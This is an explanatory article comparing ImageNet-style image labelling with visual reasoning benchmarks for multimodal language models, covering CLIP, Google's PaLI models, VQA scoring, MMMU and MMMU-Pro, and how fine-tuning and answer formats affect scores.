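# What visual reasoning benchmarks measure in multimodal language models, compared with ImageNet-style labelling

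## From choosing a label to answering a question about an image

A computer vision benchmark is a fixed set of images with reference answers that researchers use to compare systems. For most of the 2010s the main benchmark was ImageNet, where a system receives a photograph and picks one name for it out of 1,000. Today's leading systems are multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text. Their developers mostly report scores on reasoning benchmarks. Each item in these benchmarks consists of an image, a question and a reference answer, and answering takes more than naming an object. The model may have to count, compare, read a diagram or infer a cause. Some models are tested on both kinds of benchmark. Google's PaLI models, for example, handled both labelling and question answering by generating text.

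### The ImageNet test

The full ImageNet collection holds over 14 million photographs, each under a noun from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The benchmark uses a subset, now usually called ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with one label per image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose classes so that none contains another, which is why the list has 120 breeds of dog but no "dog" class. Crowd workers then looked at candidate images next to a definition and voted on whether each image contained the object. When the organisers rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, though later audits found far more errors in the validation set.

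The workers confirmed only that the object was somewhere in the picture. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, but a system that answers "apple" is marked wrong.

Performance on ImageNet is usually reported as top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first answer matches the label. On the validation set, one percentage point is 500 photographs. Because a photograph can show several objects but has only one label, the annual ImageNet competition ranked entrants by top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when none of a system's five guesses matches the label. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures put the entrants in the same order.

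A supervised classifier, meaning a model trained on labelled images to output one class from a fixed list, gets from photograph to label in two stages. A stack of layers first turns the grid of pixels into a list of numbers, the feature vector. The last layer holds one set of weights for each class and combines each set with the feature vector to give 1,000 scores, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

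p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

The class with the highest probability is the answer, and training adjusts the weights to raise the correct label's probability. The probabilities always add up to one, so a photograph of something not on the list still comes out as one of the 1,000 classes. The classifier's only input is the image, so there is no way to ask it a question.

The 2012 result made this test the field's common benchmark. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features. Such a large gap was hard to dismiss because, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out, every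 group trained on the same data and faced the same held-out test. The next year 24 teams entered, more than in the three previous years combined, and the vast majority used networks of AlexNet's type. The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

### Matching pictures with captions

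A classifier learns only the classes that somebody has labelled. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI got round this limit in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) by training on captions. They collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained a model called CLIP to match each image with its text.

CLIP is a contrastive encoder with one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector of the same length. For each batch of N image-text pairs, training computes the similarity of every image to every text, then adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N false ones score lower. With CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, that is over a billion comparisons per step. SigLIP, a later relative, replaces the softmax in this procedure with a sigmoid, so that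 each pairing becomes a separate yes-or-no decision. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) credits the change with better performance and more efficient training.

To use CLIP on ImageNet, a researcher writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a mug", encodes all 1,000 sentences, and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy this way, matching ResNet-50, a well-known supervised classifier, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Testing a model on a task without training it on that task's own examples is called zero-shot evaluation. The wording of the sentences affected accuracy, since the class name "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine. Improving the sentences and averaging over 80 of them for each class raised the ImageNet score by almost five points without changing the network.

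CLIP did much worse on some other tasks. Radford and colleagues list counting objects in synthetic scenes as a weakness, and note that non-experts can count reliably.

### From pixels to words

CLIP can rank supplied sentences but cannot write one. A multimodal model can, because it has a language model connected to a vision encoder, which turns an image into a sequence of numerical vectors. The vectors that reach the language model are called visual tokens, and it processes them alongside the words of the question.

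*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for how one model, Google's Gemma 3, converts an image into visual tokens. An image of 896 × 896 pixels is split into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. A SigLIP encoder produces one vector per patch. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to form a 16 × 16 grid of 256 visual tokens, each pooled from a block of 56 × 56 pixels. Another layer converts these tokens to the language model's input width.

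From there on the machinery is that of any language model. It writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, in the notation of *Vision Inference Former* (2026), the probabilities for the next token are

p(o_l | o_<l, Z) = softmax(W_o h_l)

where Z is the combined sequence of visual tokens and question, o_<l is the answer so far, h_l is the model's internal state at that step, and W_o is the matrix that turns this state into one score per token in the vocabulary. So a multimodal model ends in the same operation as AlexNet. It just chooses among tokens instead of classes, keeps choosing until the answer is complete, and makes every choice in the light of a question.

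Multimodal models differ in how much information from the image encoder reaches the language model. Most use the output of a single encoder layer, according to *Where to Connect?* (2026). *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that uses features from three depths of the encoder. It also merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one visual token, so the number of tokens varies with the size of the image.

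LLaVA, an early open model that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats as the minimal template, combines a pretrained CLIP encoder with a pretrained language model. Its developers froze both and first trained only the small connector between them on captioned images. When such a model answers a question about a kitchen, it can therefore draw on the picture or on what the language model had already learned about kitchens from text.

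Instead of combining pretrained parts, some recent models train the vision encoder from scratch together with the language model, and others drop the encoder and feed in patches of pixels directly. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches under matched conditions. They found that more pretraining of the encoder raised its ImageNet accuracy but did not raise the finished model's average over 16 question-answering benchmarks. Their language models were small, with at most 6.4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

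### Visual question answering

The task behind most of the newer benchmarks is visual question answering. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, defined its open form as answering a question about an image, with both question and answer in ordinary language. They collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. The question writers had to assume that labelling was solved. They were told to imagine a smart robot that could already name every object in the scene, then ask something the robot would probably fail at but any person looking at the picture could answer.

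A benchmark also has to settle what form an answer may take, and this affects the score more than one might expect.

The simplest way for a model to answer a question about an image is to choose from a fixed list of answers. The best model in *VQA* chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data, which covered about 83% of the answers people had given. Such a model is still a classifier, with a question as an extra input, and it can't give an answer that isn't on the list.

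With multiple choice, the options come with the item. Agrawal and colleagues gave 18 per question. Some were guesses from people who had not seen the image, so that the wrong options would at least sound plausible. Many newer benchmarks give four. This makes scoring trivial, but it also sets a chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would reach: 25% with four options, about 5.6% with 18. A score of 40% means rather different things in the two cases. (On ImageNet the chance level for top-1 accuracy is 0.1%, low enough to forget about.)

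Some benchmarks give the model no options and compare its free-text answer with reference answers. In *VQA*, ten people answered each question, and a model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave the same answer, so matching three people earns full marks. Answers must match exactly after capitals, articles and punctuation are standardized, so "joyful" scores zero if all ten people wrote "happy". Exact matching works tolerably when answers are short, and 89% of the answers in *VQA* were a single word.

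Longer answers need a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. A person, or now often another language model, reads the answer and awards marks. The grader can credit an explanation in any wording, but the score then depends partly on the grader.

### One photograph, four items

Imagine a photograph of a kitchen counter with three mugs next to a sink. One of the mugs is upside down.

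As an ImageNet item, the photograph has the label "coffee mug" and no question. The model must rank that class above 999 others, including similar ones such as "cup". It helps that the task and the possible answers never change, and that one of the answers is always correct. The label stays the same regardless of how many mugs there are or whether they are upright. If the model's first answer is "refrigerator", it scores zero for that image, even though a refrigerator is clearly visible in the background.

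A counting item might ask, "How many mugs are on the counter?" The model has to find every mug, including any with an unusual outline, tell them apart, and count each one only once. It no longer has to come up with the word "mug", because the question contains it. If the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Free-text answers can also be guessed, because people photograph and ask about small groups of things. In *VQA*, "2" made up 26% of answers to number questions.

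An example of a spatial question is "Which mug is upside down: the left, the middle or the right one?" The model must locate all three mugs, judge which way up each one is, and work out their order from left to right. The wording implies that there are three mugs and that exactly one is upside down, so random guessing gets about a third of such questions right.

A causal item might ask, "Why is one of the mugs upside down?" A good answer is that somebody has washed it and left it to drain. The picture doesn't show the washing, so the model has to connect the mug with the sink and use what it has learned about how people treat crockery. But the one visual fact that was hard to find, the upside-down mug, is already in the question, so anyone could write "it's drying" without opening the photograph. Exact matching is also unsuitable, because "drying", "to drain" and "someone washed it" are all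 correct. When Agrawal and colleagues scored people's answers about images against other people's answers, the participants got 86% on "how many" questions and only 21.5% on "why" questions. The low score reflects the unsuitable format more than people's ability to explain what they see, and a causal item needs answer options or a rubric.

### Shortcuts and construct validity

Answering "it's drying" without seeing the image is an example of a shortcut, a regularity in a benchmark that yields right answers without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. *VQA* gives the example "What color is the banana?", to which "yellow" is a good guess. A program that answered "yes" to every question in the dataset scored 29.66%. A model given only the question reached 50.39%, and adding the image raised that only to 57.75%. On "how many" questions, adding image features lowered accuracy from about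 44% to 40%, so the models can hardly have been counting. These were models from 2015, far weaker than current ones.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The more a counting benchmark's scores depend on counting rather than guessing, the higher its construct validity. The same concern applies to ImageNet. When a classifier's top-5 error first dropped below a person's, some called its performance "super-human". That is a fair description of choosing among 1,000 labels with five tries, but the result doesn't show whether the classifier could find an upside-down mug. Radford and colleagues raised a similar doubt about CIFAR-10, another popular labelling test. They wrote that a dataset of house numbers from street photographs plainly measures how well a system reads house numbers, but that it is unclear what "real" task CIFAR-10 measures.

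Researchers hold four main views on what the newer scores show. The first is that reasoning benchmarks measure a broader ability than labelling did, and the second is that labelling still measures something the newer tests miss. The third is that the scores reflect language knowledge more than sight, and the fourth is that the models reason well but see poorly. They disagree about whether the model used the image to answer, whether a score reflects the model or the test setup around it, and what a score shows about understanding.

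## One text interface for every visual task: the PaLI models

ImageNet and visual question answering used to need different output layers, one for 1,000 classes and another for a list of common answers. Google's PaLI models replaced both with text. *PaLI* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes an image and a query and writes a text response, whether the task is to name an object, caption a photograph or answer a question. OFA, a smaller model from earlier that year, already had a similar interface. Google's researchers tested the PaLI models on both ImageNet and question answering, so their papers provide useful early evidence on whether the two kinds of test agree. The results date from 2022 and 2023, and current models are far stronger.

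### How PaLI works

The largest version, PaLI-17B, joins two networks that Google trained separately. The vision encoder, ViT-e, has 4 billion parameters and produces one vector per patch of the image. The language model, mT5-XXL, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text in over 100 languages.

A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 visual tokens. PaLI passes all of them to the language model, whereas Gemma 3 averages neighbouring vectors first. Keeping every token takes more computing time, but averaging can lose detail. In *PaLI-X*, a paper on PaLI's 55-billion-parameter successor, Chen, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) tried averaging in a small model given four example captions. Its CIDEr score fell from 61.7 to 56.3. CIDEr compares a caption's wording with captions that people wrote for the same image, and scores can go above 100.

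The language model's encoder processes the visual tokens together with the words of the query. Its decoder then writes the answer, using the encoder's output at every step.

The query specifies the task. For the kitchen photograph, "Answer in English: how many mugs are on the counter?" should produce "3", and a request for a caption should produce a sentence. PaLI-X also gives locations as text. For the query "detect mug", it outputs four whole numbers between 0 and 999 that give the edges of a box around the mug.

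PaLI uses the same output layer for every task, so only the query changes from one task to another. A supervised classifier, by contrast, needs a new last layer and more training for every new list of labels. PaLI's tasks also share the same parameters, and the developers hoped that training on one would help with the others.

### Eight training tasks

Most of PaLI's training data came from WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images from public web pages with text in 109 languages. Much of that text is alt-text, the short description a web page attaches to an image. The developers kept about a billion image-text pairs, the tenth that scored highest for quality. They then built a mixture of eight tasks with about 1.6 billion examples in total.

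| Task | What the model receives | What it has to write | Examples (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in text | A text with passages missing, no image | The missing passages | 100 |
| Split captioning | An image and the first part of its alt-text | The rest of the alt-text | 1,000 |
| Captioning | An image | A caption in one of 35 languages | 100 |
| Reading | An image | The text visible in it | 100 |
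| Question answering | An image and a question | An answer in English | 100 |
| Question writing | An image and an answer | A question that fits | 100 |
| Object questions | An image and a question about its contents | A list of objects, or whether certain ones are there | 50 |
| Object detection | An image and a request to find objects | The objects' positions | 16 |

Nearly two thirds of the training examples are split captions, and a program generated the question-answer pairs from existing captions, so PaLI mostly learned from what people write next to pictures on the web. None of the eight tasks is ImageNet labelling. The developers also removed WebLI images that nearly duplicated any in 68 common vision datasets, to keep test images out of the training data.

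The main round of training updated only the language model and kept the vision encoder frozen. This produced slightly better captions than training both. A short extra round then trained all of PaLI-17B's parameters on 588 × 588 pixel images.

### Scoring 1,000 names

Because PaLI generates free text, it can give an accurate answer that is not on ImageNet's fixed list of 1,000 classes. For the mug photograph, it might write "a white mug next to a sink".

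Chen and colleagues got round this by not letting the model write. They had the decoder work out, for every class name, how probable that name was as an answer given the image, and took the name with the highest score. They describe the method in words. In the usual notation for a text generator, if the name of class k consists of the tokens c₁ to c_T, its score is

score(k) = log p(c₁ | Z) + log p(c₂ | c₁, Z) + … + log p(c_T | c₁ … c_T−1, Z)

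where Z is again the combined sequence of visual tokens and query. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the decoder gives "coffee" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, and "mug" a probability of 0.6 after "coffee". The name "coffee mug" then has a probability of 0.12, and it beats "cup" if "cup" has 0.1.

A text generator's score for a class depends on the class's name, whereas a classifier's softmax treats the classes as numbered positions. Each extra token multiplies the score by another number below one, so long names are at a disadvantage unless the scoring corrects for length, and a common word can beat a rare one that fits the picture better. The 1,000 probabilities also don't add up to one, because the decoder gives some probability to every other string it could write. But the answer is still whichever of the 1,000 names scores highest, so the test is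 in effect multiple choice with 1,000 options.

Scored this way, PaLI-17B reached 72.11% top-1 accuracy without training on ImageNet examples. Its developers knew of no earlier large zero-shot test of a text generator on ImageNet.

The PaLI-X paper also reports scores for models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on the benchmark's own training examples. These models did have to write the class name themselves, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. PaLI-17B reached 86.13%, and PaLI-X reached 89.19% with larger images of 756 × 756 pixels. The table also lists two scores for PaLI's vision encoder without the language model.

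| System | Trained on ImageNet's examples | How it answers | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLI-17B | No | Scores the 1,000 names | 72.11% |
| PaLI-X | No | Scores the 1,000 names | 71.16% |
| PaLI-17B | Yes | Writes the name | 86.13% |
| PaLI-X | Yes | Writes the name | 89.19% |
| ViT-e plus a text encoder | No | Matches the image to the names, as CLIP does | 85.4% |
| ViT-e alone | Yes | Picks one of 1,000 classes | 90.9% |

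Four of the six rows use the same encoder, ViT-e, and their scores run from 72% to 91%. ViT-e's output therefore contained much of the information needed to tell the objects apart, but PaLI didn't fully use it when choosing names zero-shot. The gap is even wider on ObjectNet, a harder set of object photographs, where ViT-e scored 84.9% by matching images to names and PaLI-17B scored 42.62%. The comparison is imperfect because the matching version had a text encoder trained specifically to pair images with captions. Some of PaLI's errors were also reasonable answers. Its zero-shot score rises to 76.43% on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version that accepts more than one correct label per photograph.

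### Free-text answers on VQAv2

VQAv2 is a revised version of the *VQA* benchmark. When PaLI appeared, most competing systems treated VQAv2 as a labelling task and picked the best answer from a fixed set, usually of about 3,000. PaLI generated its answers as text, using mT5's vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. This is harder than picking from a list because the scoring uses exact matching, so PaLI had to produce the expected wording.

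PaLI-17B scored 84.3%. The best system that chose from a fixed list of answers, Microsoft's BEiT-3, scored 84.0%, and the best earlier free-text system, DeepMind's Flamingo, scored 82.1%. The 0.3-point lead over BEiT-3 is small. The more interesting result is that PaLI answered in free text without losing accuracy.

PaLI's freedom to answer in any words was probably narrower in practice than it sounds. Its developers had fine-tuned it on VQAv2's training questions, from which it could learn that answers are short and which ones are most common. A model trained this way can behave much like one that chooses from a fixed list of answers.

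### A larger encoder and a larger language model

PaLI comes in several sizes, and comparing them shows what each part contributes. PaLI-15B and PaLI-17B have the same language model, but PaLI-15B uses the vision encoder ViT-G, with 1.8 billion parameters, and PaLI-17B uses ViT-e, with 4 billion.

After fine-tuning as ImageNet classifiers, the larger encoder, ViT-e, scored only slightly higher than ViT-G (90.9% against 90.5%). But switching from ViT-G to ViT-e raised PaLI's average on seven captioning and question-answering benchmarks by 3.2 points. Enlarging the language model from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters had added 3.1 points, while the larger encoder added only about 2 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that even larger encoders would help with vision-language tasks, although ImageNet scores had levelled off.

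The average mixes accuracy with CIDEr, which can exceed 100 (PaLI-17B scored 149.1 on one benchmark), so 3.2 points are not 3.2 percentage points. This is one reason to be careful about concluding that the newer benchmarks detect an improvement in vision that ImageNet misses.

ImageNet accuracy also had little room to improve, because a classifier at 90.5% is already close to the limit set by wrong and ambiguous labels. Zero-shot scores are much lower and leave more room for improvement. The same switch from ViT-G to ViT-e raised zero-shot accuracy from 70.27% to 72.11% on ImageNet and from 39.51% to 42.62% on ObjectNet. So part of the apparent disagreement arises because the 90.5% ImageNet score was already near its limit.

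Scaling the language model gives clearer evidence that the tests differ. Enlarging it from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, with the encoder unchanged, raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by only 0.21 points, from 70.06% to 70.27%, but raised the average score on the seven vision-language benchmarks by 3.1 points. Naming the object in a photograph apparently takes little language ability beyond what a 1-billion-parameter model has, while captioning and question answering benefit from more. That could be because they require more reasoning about the picture, or because a better language model writes better captions and makes better guesses.

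### Encoders trained on labels and encoders trained on captions

Google trained PaLI's vision encoders, ViT-G and ViT-e, to label images using JFT, a very large in-house collection of labelled images. PaLI therefore processed images with what was essentially a huge ImageNet-style classifier.

One weakness of this approach was reading text in images. TextVQA is a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, such as signs and packaging. PaLI-17B scored 73.06% on it when given the output of a separate text-recognition program along with the question, but 58.80% without it. For PaLI-X, Google gave the encoder extra training to predict which words appear in an image, and the score without the program rose to 71.44%. PaLI-X was also a much larger model, so the extra training can't account for the whole improvement.

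Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether to train the encoder of the next model, PaLI-3, on labels at all. In *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models*, they compared encoders that learned to classify JFT images with SigLIP encoders, which learned to match web images with their text. They tried three sizes of each and put every encoder into the same PaLI setup, with the same image size and shortened training schedule.

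They also tested the encoders alone with a linear probe, which fits a simple linear classifier to the frozen encoder's feature vectors for a few labelled examples of each class. Good accuracy means the features already separate the classes well. Averaged over eight labelling tasks, the SigLIP encoders did worse than the encoders trained on labels, so someone choosing an encoder by its probe results would have rejected SigLIP.

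Inside PaLI the order reversed. With the largest encoders, SigLIP raised the TextVQA score by 18.7 points from 31.9%, and with the two smaller sizes it added 16.2 and 13.3 points. SigLIP also raised scores on RefCOCO, a family of three benchmarks in which a model has to mark the exact region that a phrase like "the large brown dog on the left" describes. The score is the area that the marked and correct regions share, divided by the area they cover together. The gains ranged from 15.1 to 20.9 points, depending on the encoder's size and the benchmark.

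On more ordinary tasks the difference was small. The SigLIP encoders gained between 0.8 and 1.9 points on VQAv2, and the smallest one did slightly worse than its counterpart on one captioning benchmark. The two kinds of encoder differed widely on tests of reading and locating, so the experiment separates some of the newer benchmarks from labelling much more clearly than others.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of encoder sizes, because two tests ranked the same encoders in opposite orders, which a ceiling on one test can't easily produce. It also fits the mismatch Brown and colleagues found between ImageNet accuracy and question answering. The cause is less certain, because the two kinds of encoder differed in their data as well as their training task. JFT images have labels, whereas web images have captions that often mention where things are and quite possibly repeat words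 printed in the picture. SigLIP's advantage in reading may come from this data, and the experiment can't separate the data's effect from that of learning to match images with text.

The finished PaLI-3 had only 5 billion parameters, 2 billion of them in its SigLIP encoder. It scored 79.51% on TextVQA without a text-recognition program, eight points above PaLI-X, which is about eleven times its size. But it did worse than PaLI-X on AI2D, which has questions about school science diagrams (75.2% against 81.2%), and slightly worse on ChartQA, which tests chart reading. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because PaLI-X's much larger language model, with 32 billion parameters, reasons better. If they are right, the questions in a "visual" benchmark can determine whether its scores depend mainly on the encoder or on the language model.

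### Counting in PaLI-X

TallyQA, a benchmark of counting questions, separates simple questions from complex ones. To answer a simple question such as "How many mugs are there?", a model only has to find every object of one kind. A complex question such as "How many mugs are upside down?" also requires it to check each mug against a condition in the question.

PaLI-X, a general model, answered 86.0% of the simple questions correctly and 75.6% of the complex ones. MoVie, an earlier system designed for counting, scored 74.9% and 56.8%. PaLI-X's lead was larger on the complex questions, which require a model to combine language and vision.

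The PaLI-X paper calls complex counting an emergent ability, meaning one that appears rather suddenly as models grow. It bases this claim on a series of four models, all tested on 224 × 224 pixel images.

| Model | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| PaLI, 700 million parameters | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| PaLI, 3 billion | 72.0% | 56.7% |
| PaLI, 17 billion | 76.2% | 65.5% |
| PaLI-X, 55 billion | 81.3% | 71.0% |

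Accuracy on simple questions climbs fairly steadily. On complex questions it hardly changes between the two smallest models, then jumps by almost nine points. The pattern is real, but four data points are weak evidence for a threshold. The models also differ in more than total size. The step from 3 to 17 billion parameters brings both a new vision encoder and a much larger language model, and PaLI-X had a different training mixture. With images of 672 × 672 pixels, PaLI-X gained 4.6 points on complex questions, nearly as much as it had gained over PaLI-17B by being larger. Some of the small models' errors may therefore have come from images with too few pixels for counting.

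The word "emergent" also seems odd for this result. PaLI-X's pretraining mixture did not include a counting task, but the researchers fine-tuned the model on TallyQA's training questions before testing it.

### What fine-tuning and answer options add to a score

For most of the headline results, the developers made a separate copy of the pretrained PaLI model for each benchmark and trained it on that benchmark's examples. A score of 86% on VQAv2 therefore comes from a copy trained on VQAv2, and it doesn't follow that the model could answer 86% of similar questions from the public.

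Without fine-tuning on VQAv2's full training set, PaLI-X scored 57.1% when given 32 solved examples before each question, compared with 86.0% after fine-tuning. Part of this gap arises because the fine-tuned model has learned what form the answers should take, and exact matching lowers the score of a model that hasn't. Flamingo scored 67.6% with 32 examples. Chen and colleagues suspect that PaLI-X scored lower because its multimodal training had changed the language model and weakened its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

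Fine-tuning can also hide differences between models. The PaLI developers trained small versions of the model, each without one part of the eight-task mixture, then fine-tuned them. No omission lowered the VQAv2 score by more than 0.6 points, and leaving out question answering lowered it by 0.1. The developers attribute this to VQAv2's very large training set, which lets a model learn what the test needs during fine-tuning. TextVQA scores fell by up to 2.8 points. A VQAv2 score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do beforehand.

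However, a single PaLI-X fine-tuned on nine question-answering benchmarks at once scored only 0.8 points lower on average than nine separate copies, each fine-tuned on one. One model could therefore do all of these tasks, although it had still trained on examples from each benchmark.

The answer format affected scores as much as fine-tuning did. On AI2D, a multiple-choice benchmark, PaLI-X scored about 81% when it was given the options and 46.3% when it had to write the answer without them.

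Guessing accounts for some of the drop. If a model can answer 46.3% of the questions without options and guesses among four options on the rest, it should score about 60%. The other 21 points must come from something else. Options let a model rule out clearly wrong answers and pick the one closest to an incomplete answer. They also supply the exact wording that the scoring requires, and they can help a model that makes little use of the diagram. Neither 81% nor 46% is therefore a direct measure of how well the model understands science diagrams, since the higher figure includes help from the options and the lower one counts some right answers as wrong.

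This also affects comparisons between models. Much of PaLI-X's large lead on AI2D over Pix2Struct, the best previous system without outside text recognition, came from how the two models received the answer options. Pix2Struct, which had scored 42.1%, could only take them in as text drawn onto the image, whereas PaLI-X received them as ordinary text. PaLI-X was still the better model, since it stayed more than four points ahead even without the options.

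### After PaLI

In 2024 Google released PaliGemma, an open model with about 3 billion parameters that combines a SigLIP encoder with Gemma, a small language model. It kept PaLI's text interface, and Google intended it as a base for others to fine-tune on their own tasks. By then general assistants such as GPT-4 and Gemini had begun to accept images. Their developers mostly tested one model on every benchmark using ordinary prompts, instead of fine-tuning a separate copy for each. An assistant asked to count the mugs on a counter must therefore work out from the prompt alone whether to reply with "3", "three" or a full sentence.

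## The view that reasoning benchmarks measure a broader ability

People who build reasoning benchmarks argue that ImageNet scores now barely separate the best classifiers. They add that a label leaves out how many objects there are, how they are arranged, what is printed on them and why they are there. Their third argument is that people who use assistants typically upload an image such as an invoice or a wiring diagram and ask a question about it, and few need the image assigned to one of 1,000 categories.

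On this view, a model that answers many different questions about many kinds of image has a broader ability than a classifier, and reasoning benchmarks measure that ability. The view is right only if the tests are as varied as their builders intend and if doing well across them is evidence of one general ability.

### MMMU: college exams with pictures

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) has been a standard test for new multimodal models since it appeared. It is based on the idea that college exams are meant to assess skilled adults, so an AI system that matches skilled adults should be able to pass them. Most earlier benchmarks used questions about everyday scenes, which models were already answering well.

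More than 50 university students collected questions in their own subjects from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote some themselves. The benchmark covers only subjects that regularly use images, which excluded law and linguistics. To lower the risk that models had seen the answers in training, the students looked for questions whose answers were printed separately, such as at the back of the book. After the team removed duplicates and the easiest tenth, 11,550 questions remained in 30 subjects. The images include photographs, paintings, charts, maps, sheet music, chemical structures and medical scans.

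About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, and the rest need a short written answer. Models take the test zero-shot. Random guessing scores about 24%.

Ninety final-year students answered questions in their own subjects, with textbooks but without the internet, and scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. GPT-4V, the leading model in 2023, scored 55.7%. Its scores by field ranged from 41.7% in engineering to 76.3% in the humanities and social sciences.

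Yue and colleagues considered a high score on MMMU necessary for expert-level AI but not sufficient, because experts do much more than sit exams. A survey of multimodal tests, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), similarly describes MMMU as a "qualifying exam".

### What one item requires

One computer science item shows a diagram of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) and asks whether it is minimal, with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". A DFA is an imaginary machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time. Each circle in the diagram is a state, and each arrow shows which state a symbol leads to. The machine accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. It is minimal if no machine with fewer states accepts exactly the same strings.

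The model has to get part of the answer from the image. It must follow every arrow from one circle to the next, read the symbol beside it, and notice which circles have a double outline.

The model needs some knowledge that isn't in the picture, including that a double outline marks an accepting state and that a DFA is minimal when every state can be reached and no two states are equivalent. Two states are equivalent if every possible continuation of the string is either accepted from both or rejected from both.

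The rest has to be inferred. A standard method is to mark every pair of states in which one is accepting and the other isn't, then mark any pair from which the same symbol leads to a marked pair, repeating this second step until nothing changes. Any pair still unmarked could be merged. Here no states can be merged, so the answer is "yes".

GPT-4V recalled the rule about equivalent states but answered "not sure", giving as its reason that the diagram didn't show which states were accepting, although double circles marked them. Yue and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had failed to detect the circles or failed to interpret them. On a similar item, GPT-4V misread an arrow, analysed the wrong machine as a result, and called a DFA minimal when it wasn't.

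An item like this tests more than a label could, because a mistake at any stage can make the answer wrong. But a right answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because a random guess is right a third of the time, and a model that called every DFA minimal would have got the first item right without processing it.

Specialists examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. The score depended on all three, at least for that model.

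### MMMU-Pro: more options and no separate text

Language models could answer some MMMU questions without the image. To try to fix this, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, had four text-only models each answer every question ten times without the image. The researchers removed any question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time, then sampled 60 questions per subject from the rest.

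They also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o drafted the extra options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results twice. The reviewers dropped 70 questions that were only loosely related to their images, leaving 1,730.

Finally, annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a screenshot or photograph of it, varying the fonts and backgrounds. In this version, the model receives only the picture, with the question and options printed inside it. A model's official score is the average of its scores on the ten-option version and the picture version.

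GPT-4o's results from 2024 show how much each change mattered.

| Version | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU, validation questions | 69.1% | 22.1% |
| MMMU-Pro questions with four options | 64.7% | 24.9% |
| The same questions with ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% |
| The same questions printed inside the image | 49.7% | 12.4% |

Fewer lucky guesses explain only about half of the drop in GPT-4o's score when the number of options rises from four to ten. If the model had known some answers and guessed the others at random, its score of 64.7% with four options would have fallen to about 59% with ten, but it fell to 54.0%. The other five points were probably lost because longer lists contain more tempting wrong answers, since Yue and colleagues noticed that models often pick whichever option seems closest.

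Printing the question inside the image made the test harder, but apparently not because models couldn't read it. Telling GPT-4o to write out the question before solving it changed its score by only 0.3 points. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, copied the text with 88% similarity, yet its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 24.0%.

### Does MMMU-Pro still separate models?

Scores have since risen a great deal. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%.

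Vals AI, another testing company, has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have levelled off. The final table in its *MMMU Pro* (2026) covers 93 models up to September, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.64%. Vals AI used the easier four-option version, so its scores aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's if those follow the official format. The top 12 models in the table are within 2.6 points of each other, or about 45 of roughly 1,700 questions. Each score has a standard deviation of about one point, so the differences are too small to rank these models with any confidence.

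Differences are still large further down the table. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 64%, and the small version of Llama 3.2 Vision scored 39%. So the benchmark can distinguish a leading 2026 model from a leading 2024 one, but it barely ranks the current leaders. A few low scores look like the result of faults in the test setup. Qwen 3.5 Plus got 22.8%, which is worse than guessing, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash got 81.9%.

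Vals AI says the top models have slightly passed the best human score of 88.6%. The comparison is inexact because that score comes from students answering the original MMMU questions. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues only estimated human performance from the earlier answers, at 73.0% to 85.4%, and assumed that people would do equally well with the question inside the image.

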